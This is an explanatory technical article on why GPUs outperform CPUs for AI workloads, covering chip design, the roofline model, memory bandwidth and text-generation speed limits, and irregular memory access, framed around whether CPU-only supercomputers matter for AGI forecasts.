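# GPUs and CPUs for AI, and whether CPU supercomputers matter for forecasts of AGI

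## What CPUs and GPUs are, and what a neural network asks of them

AI developers train and run large neural networks mostly on graphics processing units (GPUs), which carry out many thousands of simple operations at once, rather than on central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose processors that run ordinary software. The differences between these chips explain that choice. They also affect whether forecasters of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI able to do most of the intellectual work that people do, should count supercomputers that compute only with CPUs or can largely ignore them. This question matters more than it did a year ago because LineShine, a Chinese machine without GPUs, has led the TOP500 list of the world's fastest supercomputers since June 2026.

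### How each chip spends its silicon

A thread is a single sequence of instructions that a processor carries out in order. According to NVIDIA's *Introduction* to its GPU programming guide, a CPU is designed to finish each thread as fast as possible and runs a few tens of them at once. A GPU is designed to run thousands at once, which gets more done in total even though each thread is slower.

Running a single thread fast takes a lot of chip area, mainly because threads stall. The data for the next step may still be in main memory, hundreds of clock cycles away, or the program may reach a branch (an "if") before it has the result that determines which way to go. A CPU core reduces these delays in several ways. Caches, which are small, fast memories on the chip, hold copies of data that the program has used recently or will probably use soon. Branch prediction guesses which way the program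 will go, so the core can start on that path immediately and discard the work if the guess was wrong. Out-of-order execution lets an instruction whose inputs are ready run before an earlier one that is still waiting. *Roofline* (Williams, Waterman and Patterson, 2008) found caches and out-of-order execution in nearly every desktop and server computer of the time, and current server CPUs still depend on them. In an Intel Skylake core, caches occupy about a third of the silicon and control logic another 30 percent, while the arithmetic circuits occupy about a fifth.

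GPUs started out as fixed circuits for 3D graphics, which repeat the same small calculation for every point of an image. By 2003 programmers could run their own code on parts of that pipeline, and in 2006 NVIDIA opened the chips to any kind of computation through its CUDA software. The basic block of an NVIDIA GPU is the streaming multiprocessor, loosely the counterpart of a CPU core. NVIDIA's *Advanced Kernel Programming* explains that these multiprocessors issue instructions strictly in order, without branch prediction or speculative execution. They also handle threads in groups of 32, and each group executes one common instruction at a time, so one control circuit can direct 32 lanes of arithmetic. When half the threads in a group take one side of a branch and half take the other, the group slows down because the hardware runs both sides in turn, switching off the lanes that don't belong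 to the current side.

A GPU does little prediction or reordering, so it handles latency, the delay between requesting data and receiving it, by switching to other work while it waits. To use invented but plausible numbers, if a read from memory takes 300 clock cycles and each group of threads has 20 cycles of arithmetic to do between reads, one group alone would leave the arithmetic circuits idle for 300 of every 320 cycles. Sixteen groups taking turns would keep them busy for all 320. This works only if switching between groups is fast, and on a GPU it takes no time because the multiprocessor keeps every group's state on the chip until that group finishes.

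That state takes up space too, in registers, the storage slots right next to the arithmetic circuits. According to NVIDIA's *Tuning CUDA Applications for Blackwell GPU Architecture*, each Blackwell multiprocessor has 65,536 32-bit registers (256 KB) and can hold up to 64 groups of threads at once. With all 2,048 threads present, each gets 32 registers. If each thread uses the maximum of 255, only eight groups fit, so the multiprocessor has far fewer groups to switch to when one has to wait.

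*What is a Streaming Multiprocessor?*, a glossary entry from the GPU rental company Modal, compares a large server CPU with a GPU. AMD's EPYC 9965 CPU runs 384 threads in parallel, two on each of its 192 cores, and draws at most 500 watts. NVIDIA's H100 GPU draws at most 700 watts, advances more than 16,000 threads per clock cycle and keeps over 250,000 ready. That works out to about 1.3 watts per thread on the CPU and 0.04 on the GPU. These figures overstate the GPU's advantage, because a GPU thread is one lane of a group of 32, whereas a CPU thread can use vector instructions that each work on, say, sixteen 32-bit numbers. The thread counts therefore show how the designs differ but don't measure the difference in speed.

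Much of this also applies to other accelerators, which are chips built mainly for parallel arithmetic, such as Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). The argument below about GPUs nearly always applies to them too. TPUs devote even less of the chip to control logic than GPUs do, about 2 percent in the second generation. A program that uses a GPU always starts on a CPU, which copies data into the GPU's separate memory, launches the GPU's part of the code and can wait for it to finish, as NVIDIA's *Programming Model* describes. NVIDIA's current Vera Rubin rack has 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, each CPU with 88 cores. Because GPU supercomputers also contain CPUs, a "CPU-only" supercomputer means one in which the CPUs do the arithmetic as well.

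### A layer is a matrix multiplication

A neural network turns lists of numbers into other lists of numbers, one layer after another. In the basic kind of layer, each output is a weighted sum of all the inputs, and training adjusts the weights (also called parameters). The weights of a layer with k inputs and n outputs form a table, or matrix, with k rows and n columns. If m different input lists are stacked as the rows of a second matrix, the layer computes all their outputs by multiplying that m × k matrix by the k × n matrix of weights.

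The cost is easy to count. The result has m × n entries, and each entry takes k multiplications and about k additions:

FLOP = 2 × m × n × k

FLOP here stands for floating-point operations, which are single additions or multiplications of numbers that a computer stores in a form of scientific notation. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. Scientific simulations mostly use the FP64 format, with 64 bits per number, while AI commonly uses BF16, with 16 bits (two bytes), or even shorter formats. Chips perform more operations per second on shorter numbers, so a FLOP/s figure means little unless the format is given.

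Moreira (2025), in *Why (and how) matrix processing?*, analyzes Falcon-7B, a language model with about 7 billion parameters. Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and Falcon-7B represents each token as a list of 4,544 numbers. One of its layers multiplies that list by a matrix of 4,544 × 18,176 weights. The matrix has 83 million weights, and the multiplication takes 165 million FLOP for a single token. The next step applies a simple function to each of the 18,176 results, which takes far less computation. Moreira, who works on processor design at IBM, says matrix arithmetic makes up more than 95 percent of all the computation in a language model.

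*All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model* by researchers at Google DeepMind, reaches much the same view by going through the transformer, the design behind current language models, operation by operation. Attention, the step that relates each token to the others in the text, is the exception. It also consists of matrix products, but the computation it needs per token grows with the length of the text. During training, attention takes more computation than everything else only when the number of tokens in the text is more than eight times the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. For a model with lists of 8,000 numbers, that happens at about 64,000 tokens.

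Neural networks suit GPUs partly because researchers chose designs that GPUs run well. As matrices grow, the arithmetic needed to multiply them grows with the cube of their size, while the data grows only with the square. How To Scale Your Model calls this extremely unusual for an algorithm and a large part of the reason researchers chose designs full of matrix products.

### Training, prefill and decode

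Running one token through a model with P parameters takes about 2P FLOP, a multiplication and an addition for each weight, so Falcon-7B needs about 14 billion FLOP per token.

Training takes three times as much computation per token as running the model. The model first processes a text forwards, and the training program compares its predictions with the actual text. In the backward pass that follows, every layer requires two more matrix products of the same size as the original one. The first calculates how the error would change with each weight. The second calculates how it would change with each of the layer's inputs, which is used to work out the corrections to the layer before it. These two products add 4P to the original 2P, which gives the standard estimate of 6 FLOP per parameter per token. Since the whole training text exists in advance, the model can process thousands of tokens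 together. Moreira cites batches of up to 15,360 in the training of DeepSeek V3, a Chinese language model.

A trained model runs in two stages. In prefill, it reads the user's prompt and processes all the tokens in parallel, since they are already available, so the m in the formula is the length of the prompt. In decode, it writes its answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the one before, so m falls to 1. The FLOP count per token stays the same, but the matrix-matrix product becomes a matrix-vector product. Moreira calls matrix-matrix products the computer architect's dream and matrix-vector products the nightmare.

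The usual remedy is to enlarge the batch, the set of inputs the chip processes together. If 200 people are waiting for answers from the same model, the server can stack their 200 current tokens into one matrix and use each weight 200 times per read from memory. Frye (2025) points out in *What every AI engineer needs to know about GPUs* that a program can also fill a batch by generating many candidate answers to one prompt, then test which of them works. In both cases the extra tokens add almost no time, as long as the arithmetic circuits would otherwise have been idle.

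Moreira is less enthusiastic about batching. It doesn't speed up any individual answer, requests have to wait for one another, and a full batch gradually empties because answers end at different lengths, though newer server software refills it. He grants that batching lowers costs, which matters a lot to large providers, but wonders how practical it is in most other settings. For example, someone running a model at home for a single user has only one request in each batch.

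### The roofline model

FLOP/s alone doesn't explain why a matrix-vector product performs so much worse with the same number of operations per token. The explanation also depends on memory bandwidth, which is the number of bytes per second that a chip can read from or write to its main memory. Higher bandwidth doesn't reduce latency, the wait before the first byte arrives, just as adding pipes side by side delivers more water per second but doesn't make the first drop arrive sooner.

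Every computation then has two minimum times. The arithmetic takes at least FLOP ÷ peak FLOP/s, and the data movement takes at least bytes ÷ bandwidth. Chips can usually do both at once, so the longer of the two sets the pace. Dividing the FLOP by that longer time gives the rule that Williams and his co-authors named the roofline model, after the shape of its graph:

attainable FLOP/s = min(peak FLOP/s, bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

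Arithmetic intensity is the number of FLOP a computation performs for each byte it moves to or from main memory. On a roofline plot, the slanted and flat parts of the roof meet at the ridge point, where intensity equals peak FLOP/s divided by bandwidth. Memory bandwidth limits the speed of computations below that intensity, leaving some of the arithmetic circuits idle, while peak FLOP/s limits the speed of those above it.

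For a matrix product in BF16, with two bytes per number and each matrix crossing the memory connection once, the intensity is

mnk ÷ (mk + kn + mn), which equals 1 ÷ (1/m + 1/n + 1/k)

The second form shows that intensity depends mostly on the smallest of the three dimensions. For an 8,192 × 8,192 weight matrix, NVIDIA's *Matrix Multiplication Background User's Guide* gives an intensity of 124 FLOP per byte with 128 inputs and 2,730 with 8,192 inputs. In language models, n and k are in the thousands while m is often small, so How To Scale Your Model's *All About Rooflines* approximates the intensity as the number of tokens in the batch.

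NVIDIA specifies its current Rubin GPU at 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in BF16 and 19.2 × 10¹² bytes per second from its high-bandwidth memory, which is stacks of memory chips right beside the processor. Its ridge point is therefore 208 FLOP per byte. The GPU has to read the Falcon-7B layer's weights from that memory every time it runs the layer, because the full model takes up about 14 GB in BF16, while the largest cache on a Blackwell GPU holds 126 MB.

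| One Falcon-7B layer on a Rubin GPU, BF16 | 1 token | 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP | 165 million | 165 billion |
| Bytes moved | 165 million | 211 million |
| Arithmetic intensity (FLOP per byte) | 1 | 784 |
| Minimum time for the arithmetic | 0.04 microseconds | 41 microseconds |
| Minimum time for moving the data | 8.6 microseconds | 11 microseconds |
| Attainable share of peak FLOP/s | 0.5% | 100% |

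The GPU takes less than five times as long to process a thousand tokens as to process one. With a single token, it spends almost all its time fetching weights and would run just as fast with 99 percent fewer arithmetic circuits. For this layer, the arithmetic starts to take longer than fetching the weights at about 220 tokens.

Batching works because tokens share weights. It helps less in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many alternative weight matrices, so fewer tokens share each matrix. It doesn't help operations that have no data to share. For example, the dot product of two BF16 vectors, which multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results, stays at half a FLOP per byte however long the vectors are.

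The roofline is also only an upper limit on performance. How To Scale Your Model reports that H100s usually reach only 80 to 85 percent of their advertised peak, and NVIDIA warns that the calculation leaves out work such as the instructions that compute memory addresses.

The formula also applies to a CPU, using the CPU's own peak and bandwidth, and it shows that a GPU's lead depends on the workload. When a model writes one token at a time for one user, the lead is roughly the ratio between the two chips' memory bandwidths. In training and in prefill with long prompts, it is closer to the ratio between their peak FLOP/s in the model's number format, and that ratio can be much larger. The roofline is a poor guide for programs that jump around in memory, because it assumes that data arrive in a steady stream. For those programs, latency matters again.

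## Memory bandwidth and the speed of generating text

When a model generates text for one user, the chip spends nearly all its time fetching weights, so the speed depends mainly on the memory that holds them. Large AI accelerators use stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Most server CPUs use DDR, which comes on modules that plug into the circuit board. Both are made of dynamic random-access memory (DRAM) chips and differ mainly in how they connect to the processor.

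### Why HBM is faster than DDR

*Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) lists figures for a stack of HBM4, the newest generation of HBM, and a DDR5 module. Both run at 6.4 billion bits per second per wire. The stack delivers 1,638 GB/s and the module 51 GB/s, a 32-fold difference that arises entirely because the stack has 2,048 data wires and the module has 64.

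A circuit board has no room for that many wires, because its wires are thick compared with those on a chip. A DDR module also sits centimetres from the processor, and its signals pass through a connector, the board and the processor's socket. Long wires take more energy to drive at high speed. HBM instead consists of up to 16 memory chips, stacked and joined by vertical connections through the silicon. The stack sits millimetres from the processor in the same package, where the wiring can be far finer.

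AMD's newest GPU and CPU differ in the same way. Chips and Cheese's *AMD's Instinct MI455X* reports that the GPU has 12 HBM4 stacks with 2,048 data wires each, or 24,576 in all. AMD's EPYC 9006 CPUs have 16 memory channels with 64 data wires each, or 1,024 in all. Each of the CPU's wires is faster, at 12.8 billion bits per second against about 7.6 billion for the GPU's, but the GPU has 14 times the bandwidth because it has so many more wires.

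HBM is no better on latency, which Ma and Patterson put between 10 and 100 nanoseconds for both kinds.

HBM's extra bandwidth comes with less capacity. By Ma and Patterson's figures, matching the bandwidth of one 48 GB HBM4 stack would take 32 DDR5 modules, which would hold 2,048 GB but draw 384 watts, compared with 40 for the stack. HBM is also an expensive way to add capacity, and designers can't add stacks indefinitely. Adiletta, Wei and Brooks (2026) point out in *RPU* that every stack needs a dense row of connections along the edge of the processor. Doubling a chip's length and width quadruples the area for arithmetic but only doubles the edge available for memory connections.

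Ma and Patterson find that HBM cost 1.35 times as much per gigabyte in 2025 as in 2023, while the older DDR4 fell to 0.54 times its 2022 price by 2025. Demand from AI has since pushed up the price of all memory. Matsuoka reports in *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030* (2026) that contract prices for ordinary DRAM rose about 90 percent in a single quarter at the start of 2026, as the three suppliers shifted most of their production to HBM and server memory. He expects little new factory capacity before 2027 or 2028, and estimates that memory makes up 40 to 50 percent of the cost of an accelerator's parts. Ma and Patterson believe the earlier pattern will return in the long run, but for now the shortage also raises the cost of servers that use DDR.

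### The speed limit for one user

To write one token, a chip has to read every weight that the token uses. That sets a ceiling on decode speed:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of active weights

Active weights are the ones the model uses for a given token. An ordinary ("dense") model uses all of its weights for each token, while a mixture-of-experts model uses only a small part of them.

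A dense model with 70 billion parameters stored at 8 bits each takes up 70 GB. A CPU with 12 channels of DDR5-6400 memory has a bandwidth of 614 GB/s (12 channels × 8 bytes × 6.4 billion transfers per second), so it can generate at most about 9 tokens per second with this model. An H100 GPU, at 3,350 GB/s, can reach about 48, and NVIDIA's current Rubin GPU can reach 274.

Nine tokens per second is faster than most people read, but current models often write long chains of reasoning before they answer. Generating 10,000 tokens of reasoning at maximum speed would take the CPU 19 minutes, the H100 three and a half minutes and Rubin 36 seconds.

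The table shows the result of the same division for other chips. Most of the figures come from NVIDIA and from AMD, whose comparison also covers Intel's Xeon 6. The AMD and Intel CPUs use plug-in memory modules, so their capacities assume one 64 GB module per channel and would be higher with larger modules.

| Chip | Memory | Capacity | Bandwidth | Ceiling with 70 GB of active weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
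| AMD EPYC 9005 CPU | DDR5, 12 channels | 768 GB | 0.61 TB/s | 9 tokens/s |
| Intel Xeon 6 CPU | Faster DDR5 modules, 12 channels | 768 GB | 0.84 TB/s | 12 tokens/s |
| NVIDIA Vera CPU | LPDDR5X (low-power DRAM) | 1,500 GB | 1.2 TB/s | 17 tokens/s |
| AMD EPYC 9006 CPU | Faster DDR5 modules, 16 channels | 1,024 GB | 1.64 TB/s | 23 tokens/s |
| NVIDIA H100 GPU (2022) | HBM3 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 48 tokens/s |
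| Google Ironwood TPU | HBM3E | 192 GB | 7.37 TB/s | 105 tokens/s |
| NVIDIA B300 GPU | HBM3E | 288 GB | 8 TB/s | 114 tokens/s |
| NVIDIA Rubin GPU | HBM4 | 288 GB | 19.2 TB/s | 274 tokens/s |
| AMD MI455X GPU | HBM4 | 432 GB | 23.3 TB/s | 333 tokens/s |

Server CPUs have improved quickly. The EPYC 9006 has nearly triple the bandwidth of its predecessor, but that is still only half the bandwidth of the four-year-old H100 GPU and a twelfth of Rubin's. TechRadar's *AMD's Venice is the first 2nm x86 server chip* reports that the full EPYC 9006 range won't be out until 2027.

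More FLOP/s wouldn't raise any of these ceilings, but storing each weight in fewer bits would. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same calculation and notes that going from 16 bits per weight to 4 quadruples every ceiling. Memory bandwidth rose by about the same factor over two generations of NVIDIA GPUs, from the A100 to the B200.

Speculative decoding is another way around the limit set by memory bandwidth. A small model predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, so reading the weights once can produce more than one token. Adiletta and his co-authors note that this works only with small batches, because it uses arithmetic capacity that a large batch would already have filled.

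### What changes when many users share the weights

With 16-bit weights, arithmetic intensity is roughly equal to the batch size, so the limit on speed shifts from memory bandwidth to arithmetic when the batch size reaches the chip's ridge point. An H100 can do 989 TFLOP/s (trillion FLOP per second) in BF16, or 295 FLOP for every byte it can read from memory. Until the batch size reaches about 295, adding users barely lengthens each step, so total output grows almost in proportion to the number of users.

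Storing the weights at 8 bits doubles the intensity, but the H100 also does 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast, so the crossover doesn't change. The crossover differs on newer GPUs. AMD lists 5,000 TFLOP/s in BF16 for the MI455X, which puts its crossover at about 215 users. Rubin's is 208, but it rises to about 456 with 8-bit weights and arithmetic.

CPUs reach their arithmetic limit with far fewer users. *DualPace* (2026), which describes a system for splitting text generation between a GPU and a CPU, cites a measured 40 TFLOP/s in BF16 for Intel's Granite Rapids, a Xeon 6 design whose cores include matrix units. With 0.84 TB/s of bandwidth, arithmetic becomes the limit at about 47 users. For one user, the H100's maximum speed is four times this CPU's. With large batches it is about 20 times this CPU's, assuming that the H100 reaches 80 percent of its peak arithmetic rate.

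*DualPace* also compares a small 12-core Xeon with an RTX 4090, a desktop GPU, on the main weight multiplications of the 8-billion-parameter model Llama-3.1-8B. Across batches of 1 to 1,024 tokens, the CPU is up to nearly 100 times slower when it uses only its vector instructions, and roughly 10 times slower with its matrix units. A larger Xeon would be faster, but a tenfold slowdown is still a large disadvantage for a company with enough requests to fill its batches.

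In practice, two things keep batches from working as well as this.

**Stored keys and values.** For attention, the software stores two lists of numbers, called the key and the value, for each earlier token in every layer, which saves recomputing them. The chip has to read them at every step. Users share the model's weights, but each has a different text and therefore different keys and values. If B is the number of users, W the size of the weights and K the size of one user's stored keys and values, the limit becomes

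total tokens per second ≤ B × bandwidth ÷ (W + B × K)

As B grows, this approaches bandwidth ÷ K, and adding users barely increases total output. Llama-3.1-8B has 16 GB of weights in BF16 and stores 131,072 bytes per token, so a text of 16,384 tokens takes up 2.15 GB. With texts of this length, the limit on a Rubin GPU is about 1,050 tokens per second for one user and 8,300 for a hundred combined. That is eight times the output of one user, compared with 38 times for texts of 2,048 tokens. At the longer length, Rubin's 288 GB fills up at about 126 users, before the crossover of 208.

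**Mixture-of-experts models.** Each layer of DeepSeek V3 has 256 experts, which are alternative sets of weights, and sends each token to eight of them. Each expert therefore processes an average of one token in 32, and giving every expert 295 tokens would take a batch of more than 9,000 tokens.

Small batches help little with a mixture-of-experts model. If tokens picked their experts at random, one token would use 3 percent of the experts in a layer, and 32 tokens together would use 64 percent. The chip would then read about 20 times as much expert data to produce 32 times as many tokens, which is only 1.6 times as many tokens per byte read. A big provider can collect thousands of simultaneous requests and spread the experts over many GPUs. A company running the model for its own staff usually can't, so bandwidth matters to it even with dozens of users.

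### Measured speeds

Real systems fall well short of these ceilings, and fast GPUs can fall further short than slow ones. Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, timed models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on four NVIDIA GPUs, with one user and 16-bit weights. The slowest GPU was the L4, a small data-center card with 300 GB/s of bandwidth. Running Qwen-2.5-7B on a text of about 2,000 tokens, the L4 generated 16 tokens per second and the H100 generated 67. The H100 was only about four times as fast, though it has 11 times the bandwidth. The L4 reached 81 percent of the speed its memory bandwidth allowed, while the H100 reached 27 percent.

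Chen blames the time the CPU takes to launch the many small programs that make up each step on the GPU. This overhead adds little time on a slow GPU but takes up much of the step on a fast one. To test this, he used CUDA Graphs, a feature that records the sequence of launches and replays it at once. It made the H100 1.26 times as fast and the L4 only 1.03 times, which fits his explanation. But the H100 still needed 11.8 milliseconds per token, at least two and a half times the minimum, so something besides launch overhead must also be slowing it down.

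Adiletta and his co-authors found a similar shortfall with software that companies use to serve models. They ran Llama3-70B with 8-bit weights on four H100s for 32 users, with prompts of 16,000 tokens. During decode, the GPUs used 32 percent of their memory bandwidth. The researchers blame launch overhead too, along with memory delays that the GPU can't hide and matrices that are too small. In separate tests, an H100 reached full bandwidth only when handling more than about 1 GB of data at a time, far more than a typical weight matrix contains. During prefill, the four GPUs reached 70 percent of their peak arithmetic and drew an average of 634 watts each, compared with 240 watts during decode.

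Bandwidth can also understate the difference between two chips. The research firm SemiAnalysis tested GPUs running DeepSeek R1, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, on prompts of about 8,000 tokens. When each user gets 50 tokens per second, *Running DeepSeek R1 on B300* gives 1,779 tokens per second per GPU, or about 36 users. *Running DeepSeek R1 on MI300X* gives 240 for an older AMD GPU, or about five users. The B300 has 1.5 times the bandwidth of the MI300X but produced 7.4 times as many tokens. This is probably partly because the B300 tests included 4-bit versions, while the MI300X tests used only 8-bit numbers. The speed target also matters, because each step has to finish within 20 milliseconds, and a chip that barely meets this limit with a few users can't serve more.

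Without speculative decoding, no CPU in the table could reach that speed, even for one user with 8-bit weights. DeepSeek R1 uses about 37 billion of its parameters per token, so a Xeon 6 could generate at most 23 tokens per second and an EPYC 9006 at most 44.

CPUs can also generate text much more slowly than their memory bandwidth allows. ServeTheHome's *Running the Deepseek-R1 671B Model at FP16 Fidelity Alongside Virtualized Workloads* reports tests of DeepSeek R1 with 16-bit weights on a server with two 192-core EPYC 9965 CPUs. The weights take up 1.34 TB, and each CPU has direct access to only about 768 GB, so the model had to span both CPUs' memory. Quite a few configurations generated only 0.1 tokens per second, mostly because they were poorly matched to the hardware, for example by ignoring which memory belonged to which CPU. ServeTheHome says this made them an order of magnitude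 slower, which suggests that the better runs reached around 1 token per second, compared with the roughly 17 that the two CPUs' combined bandwidth would allow.

CPUs are better suited to smaller models. Lenovo Press' *Power-Efficient LLM Inference with Intel Xeon 6 Processors* tested Llama 3.1-8B on three Xeon 6 models without a GPU, with up to 128 simultaneous users, and argues that many companies don't need a GPU for models of this size. Lenovo sells the servers, so it has an interest in that conclusion. In the tests, each user got text more slowly and waited longer for the first token as more people shared the CPU.

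### When more memory beats faster memory

CPUs compare best with GPUs on sparse models that don't fit in a GPU's memory. A mixture-of-experts model has to store all its weights but reads only the active ones for each token. This suits a CPU with DDR, which has plenty of memory capacity but little bandwidth.

GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, has 744 billion parameters and uses 40 billion of them per token. Matsuoka calculates that at 8 bits the model needs roughly 750 GB of memory, not counting stored keys and values, which means about ten H100s or three GB300s (the B300 sold together with a CPU). One EPYC 9006 with 1 TB of memory could hold the model and generate up to 41 tokens per second, and a Vera could generate up to 30. A dense model of the same size would generate only about 2 tokens per second on the EPYC.

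*Cost Effective Deployment of DeepSeek R1 with Intel Xeon 6 CPU* (LMSYS, 2025) describes how Intel engineers ran DeepSeek R1 on a single server with Xeon 6 CPUs and no GPU, at what they call a fraction of the usual cost. They say the model normally needs 8 or even 16 high-end accelerators because of its memory requirements.

This advantage is shrinking as GPUs gain memory. At 4 bits per weight, GLM-5.2 takes 372 GB and fits on one MI455X with 60 GB to spare. Large operators don't need to fit a model on one GPU, since a Vera Rubin rack has 20.7 TB of HBM shared among its 72 GPUs. The CPU is most attractive to someone who wants to run a very large model, has few requests and doesn't want to buy several GPUs. Many researchers and small companies are in this position, but they account for little of the world's AI computing.

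Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* (2026) argues that slower, cheaper memory could have a much bigger role because AI agents will increasingly do long jobs with no human waiting for each answer. Speed would then matter less than the capacity to store context, and ordinary DRAM would often be good enough.

That may be right about storing context, but the argument is weaker for the weights, which the chip has to read however patient the user is. Ma and Patterson's figures imply that DDR5 uses about 0.24 joules per gigabyte read and HBM4 about 0.024. For GLM-5.2's 40 GB of active weights, that comes to 9 joules per token with DDR5 and 1 with HBM4. Patient users also make it easier to fill large batches, which help a GPU more than a CPU.

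### How much of the bandwidth gap comes from the processor

The GPUs in AI data centers have more memory bandwidth than CPUs, but not all GPUs do. NVIDIA's L4 has less than half the bandwidth of an EPYC 9005. Intel's Core Ultra 7 258V laptop chip has a CPU and a GPU that share the same memory, and *Pushing the Envelope of LLM Inference with Ultra-Low-Bit Quantized Models* (2025) reports a measured 97 GB/s for both. An Intel graphics card with its own GDDR6 graphics memory delivers up to 608 GB/s. Intel has also announced a data-center GPU, Crescent Island, which Wccftech describes as having 480 GB of "cost-optimized" LPDDR5X, the kind of memory NVIDIA uses for its Vera CPU.

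CPUs can have fast memory too. *Striking the Right Balance between Compute and Copy* (2025) gives about 500 GB/s for typical CPU servers, but up to 7 TB/s for Microsoft's HBv5 cloud servers, which use CPUs with HBM. That is twice the bandwidth of an H100.

*DECA* (Gerogiannis, Eyerman and colleagues, 2025) studied Llama2-70B on the same design of server CPU, Intel's Sapphire Rapids, with either DDR5 memory at 260 GB/s or HBM at 850 GB/s. With batches of up to 16 tokens, multiplying by the weights took more than 95 percent of the time per token with DDR5 and 86 to 90 percent with HBM. For 16-bit weights and a batch of four, memory bandwidth was the limit with both kinds of memory. So for small batches, most of the speed gap between a CPU and a GPU comes from their memory.

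The processor matters more when the memory is fast. When Gerogiannis and his colleagues compressed the weights, the CPU had to unpack them before multiplying. With DDR5, it kept up except at the most extreme compression. With HBM, every compressed version fell short of the roofline, by up to a factor of five, because the CPU's vector units couldn't unpack the weights as fast as the memory supplied them.

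With large batches, the CPU's slower arithmetic would be a bigger weakness. If Intel gave a Granite Rapids CPU the memory of an H100, the two chips would have the same maximum speed for a single user. But at 40 TFLOP/s, arithmetic would start to limit the CPU at about 12 users, and the H100 only at nearly 300.

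## Scattered and irregular memory access

GPUs are faster than CPUs at some kinds of scattered memory access, but not all. People who explain why AI runs on GPUs sometimes add that GPUs are better at "arbitrary memory operations", meaning reads and writes all over memory instead of in a steady stream. That phrase can refer to three things.

In a gather, a program reads the values stored at a list of positions in memory. No read depends on another, so the chip can have thousands of them under way at once. A scatter does the same with writes. Often the program has to add to the stored values, and two additions may hit the same position. To avoid losing either one, it uses atomic operations, which read, change and write a value in one indivisible step. In pointer chasing, each read returns the address of the next one, so the chip can't start a read until the previous one has finished.

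GPUs do gathers and scatters many times faster than CPUs if there are enough of them at once and the data are in the GPU's own memory. CPUs are faster at following a single chain of pointers. Real programs often fall between these two cases. *Spatter* (Lavin, Young and colleagues, 2018) introduced a benchmark for gathers and scatters because the usual tests covered only evenly spaced or completely random positions, while modern applications have more complex patterns.

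### Keeping enough requests in flight

A long wait for each piece of data doesn't have to slow a program down if the chip asks for many pieces at once. Little's law, a rule from the study of queues, gives the amount of data that must be on its way at any moment to use the full memory bandwidth:

bytes in flight = bandwidth × latency

The table applies this to an H100 with 3.35 TB/s of memory bandwidth and a server CPU with 614 GB/s from 12 channels of DDR5. The GPU requests at least 32 bytes at a time, and the CPU requests 64 bytes, called a cache line.

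| | Latency | Bytes in flight | Requests in flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, assumed latency | 600 ns | 2.0 MB | 63,000 |
| H100, measured latency | 353 ns | 1.2 MB | 37,000 |
| CPU, assumed latency | 100 ns | 61 KB | 960 |
| CPU, latency inferred from tests | about 150 ns | 92 KB | 1,440 |

In *Concurrency Response of Plain Global Loads on the NVIDIA H100*, Manjunath and Ramachandra M (2026) timed a chain of dependent reads on an otherwise idle H100. Reads took 17 ns from the nearest cache, 145 ns from the larger shared cache and 353 ns from HBM, the GPU's main memory. *Dissecting the NVIDIA Hopper Architecture through Microbenchmarking and Multiple Level Analysis* (2025) gives ratios between these levels, which imply that a read from main memory takes about 400 clock cycles, or 200 to 300 ns on data-center GPUs.

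The CPU figure has to be inferred. *Performance and Energy Benefits of MRDIMMs* (Díaz, Carmin and colleagues, 2026) compares two kinds of DDR5 module on an Intel Granite Rapids server. The faster kind cut idle memory latency by about 5 ns, which improved latency benchmarks by 3 to 4 percent, so the total latency must have been around 125 to 170 ns. All these latencies are longer than the 10 to 100 ns that Ma and Patterson give for the memory itself, because a request also has to travel through the processor's caches and internal connections.

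Memory is even slower when it is busy, because requests have to queue. Díaz and colleagues found that the two kinds of module differed in latency by hundreds of nanoseconds when running close to full bandwidth. The assumed 600 ns is therefore too high for an idle H100 but may be about right for a busy one.

A GPU's memory requests come from its threads, and an H100 can hold about 270,000 of them. Even with a latency of 600 ns, it reaches full bandwidth when fewer than a quarter of its threads are each waiting for one 32-byte piece of data. But more requests can also reduce bandwidth. In Manjunath and Ramachandra M's main test, in which threads read neighbouring data, bandwidth peaked at about 3,050 GB/s with two reads per thread and was 35 percent lower with eight. They ruled out some explanations but didn't find the cause.

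A CPU core runs only one or two threads, so it has to overlap several reads within each thread. Out-of-order execution overlaps some reads, and prefetchers, circuits that predict which data the program will need and request them early, overlap more. Programmers can also insert prefetch instructions. *Analysis and Evaluation of Using Microsecond-Latency Memory for In-Memory Indices and Caches* (2025) cites earlier work in which a core could queue only about ten prefetches. At ten per core, handling 960 requests at once would take 96 cores.

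Current cores can do much better when they access data in order. Moore, Green and McIntosh-Smith (2026), in *NVIDIA Vera*, measured 725 GB/s from just 12 cores of NVIDIA's Vera CPU. That is 60 GB/s per core, which at a latency of 100 ns would mean more than 90 cache lines in flight per core. But the test used sequential data, which makes the next address easy to predict, and a prefetcher can't predict random addresses.

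AMD's MI300A, the chip in the El Capitan supercomputer, allows a cleaner comparison because its CPU cores and GPU share the same HBM. *Dissecting CPU-GPU Unified Physical Memory on AMD MI300A APUs* (Wahlgren, Schieffer and colleagues, 2025) measured a latency of about 240 ns from the CPU and 340 ns from the GPU. The 24 CPU cores reached 208 GB/s, while the GPU reached 3.5 to 3.6 TB/s. The GPU had higher bandwidth despite its higher latency because it kept more data in flight, about 1.2 MB compared with the CPU's 50 KB by Little's law. Core count wasn't the CPU's only limit, since with some ways of allocating memory its bandwidth peaked at about 180 GB/s with nine cores in use and was slightly lower with all 24.

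### How much of each request is useful

GPU programmers try to make neighbouring threads read neighbouring data. If the 32 threads of a group each read a 4-byte number and the numbers are side by side, the hardware merges, or coalesces, the reads into one 128-byte line of four 32-byte sectors. If the numbers are scattered, the GPU has to fetch 32 sectors, or 1,024 bytes, to get 128 bytes of useful data, which wastes seven eighths of the bandwidth.

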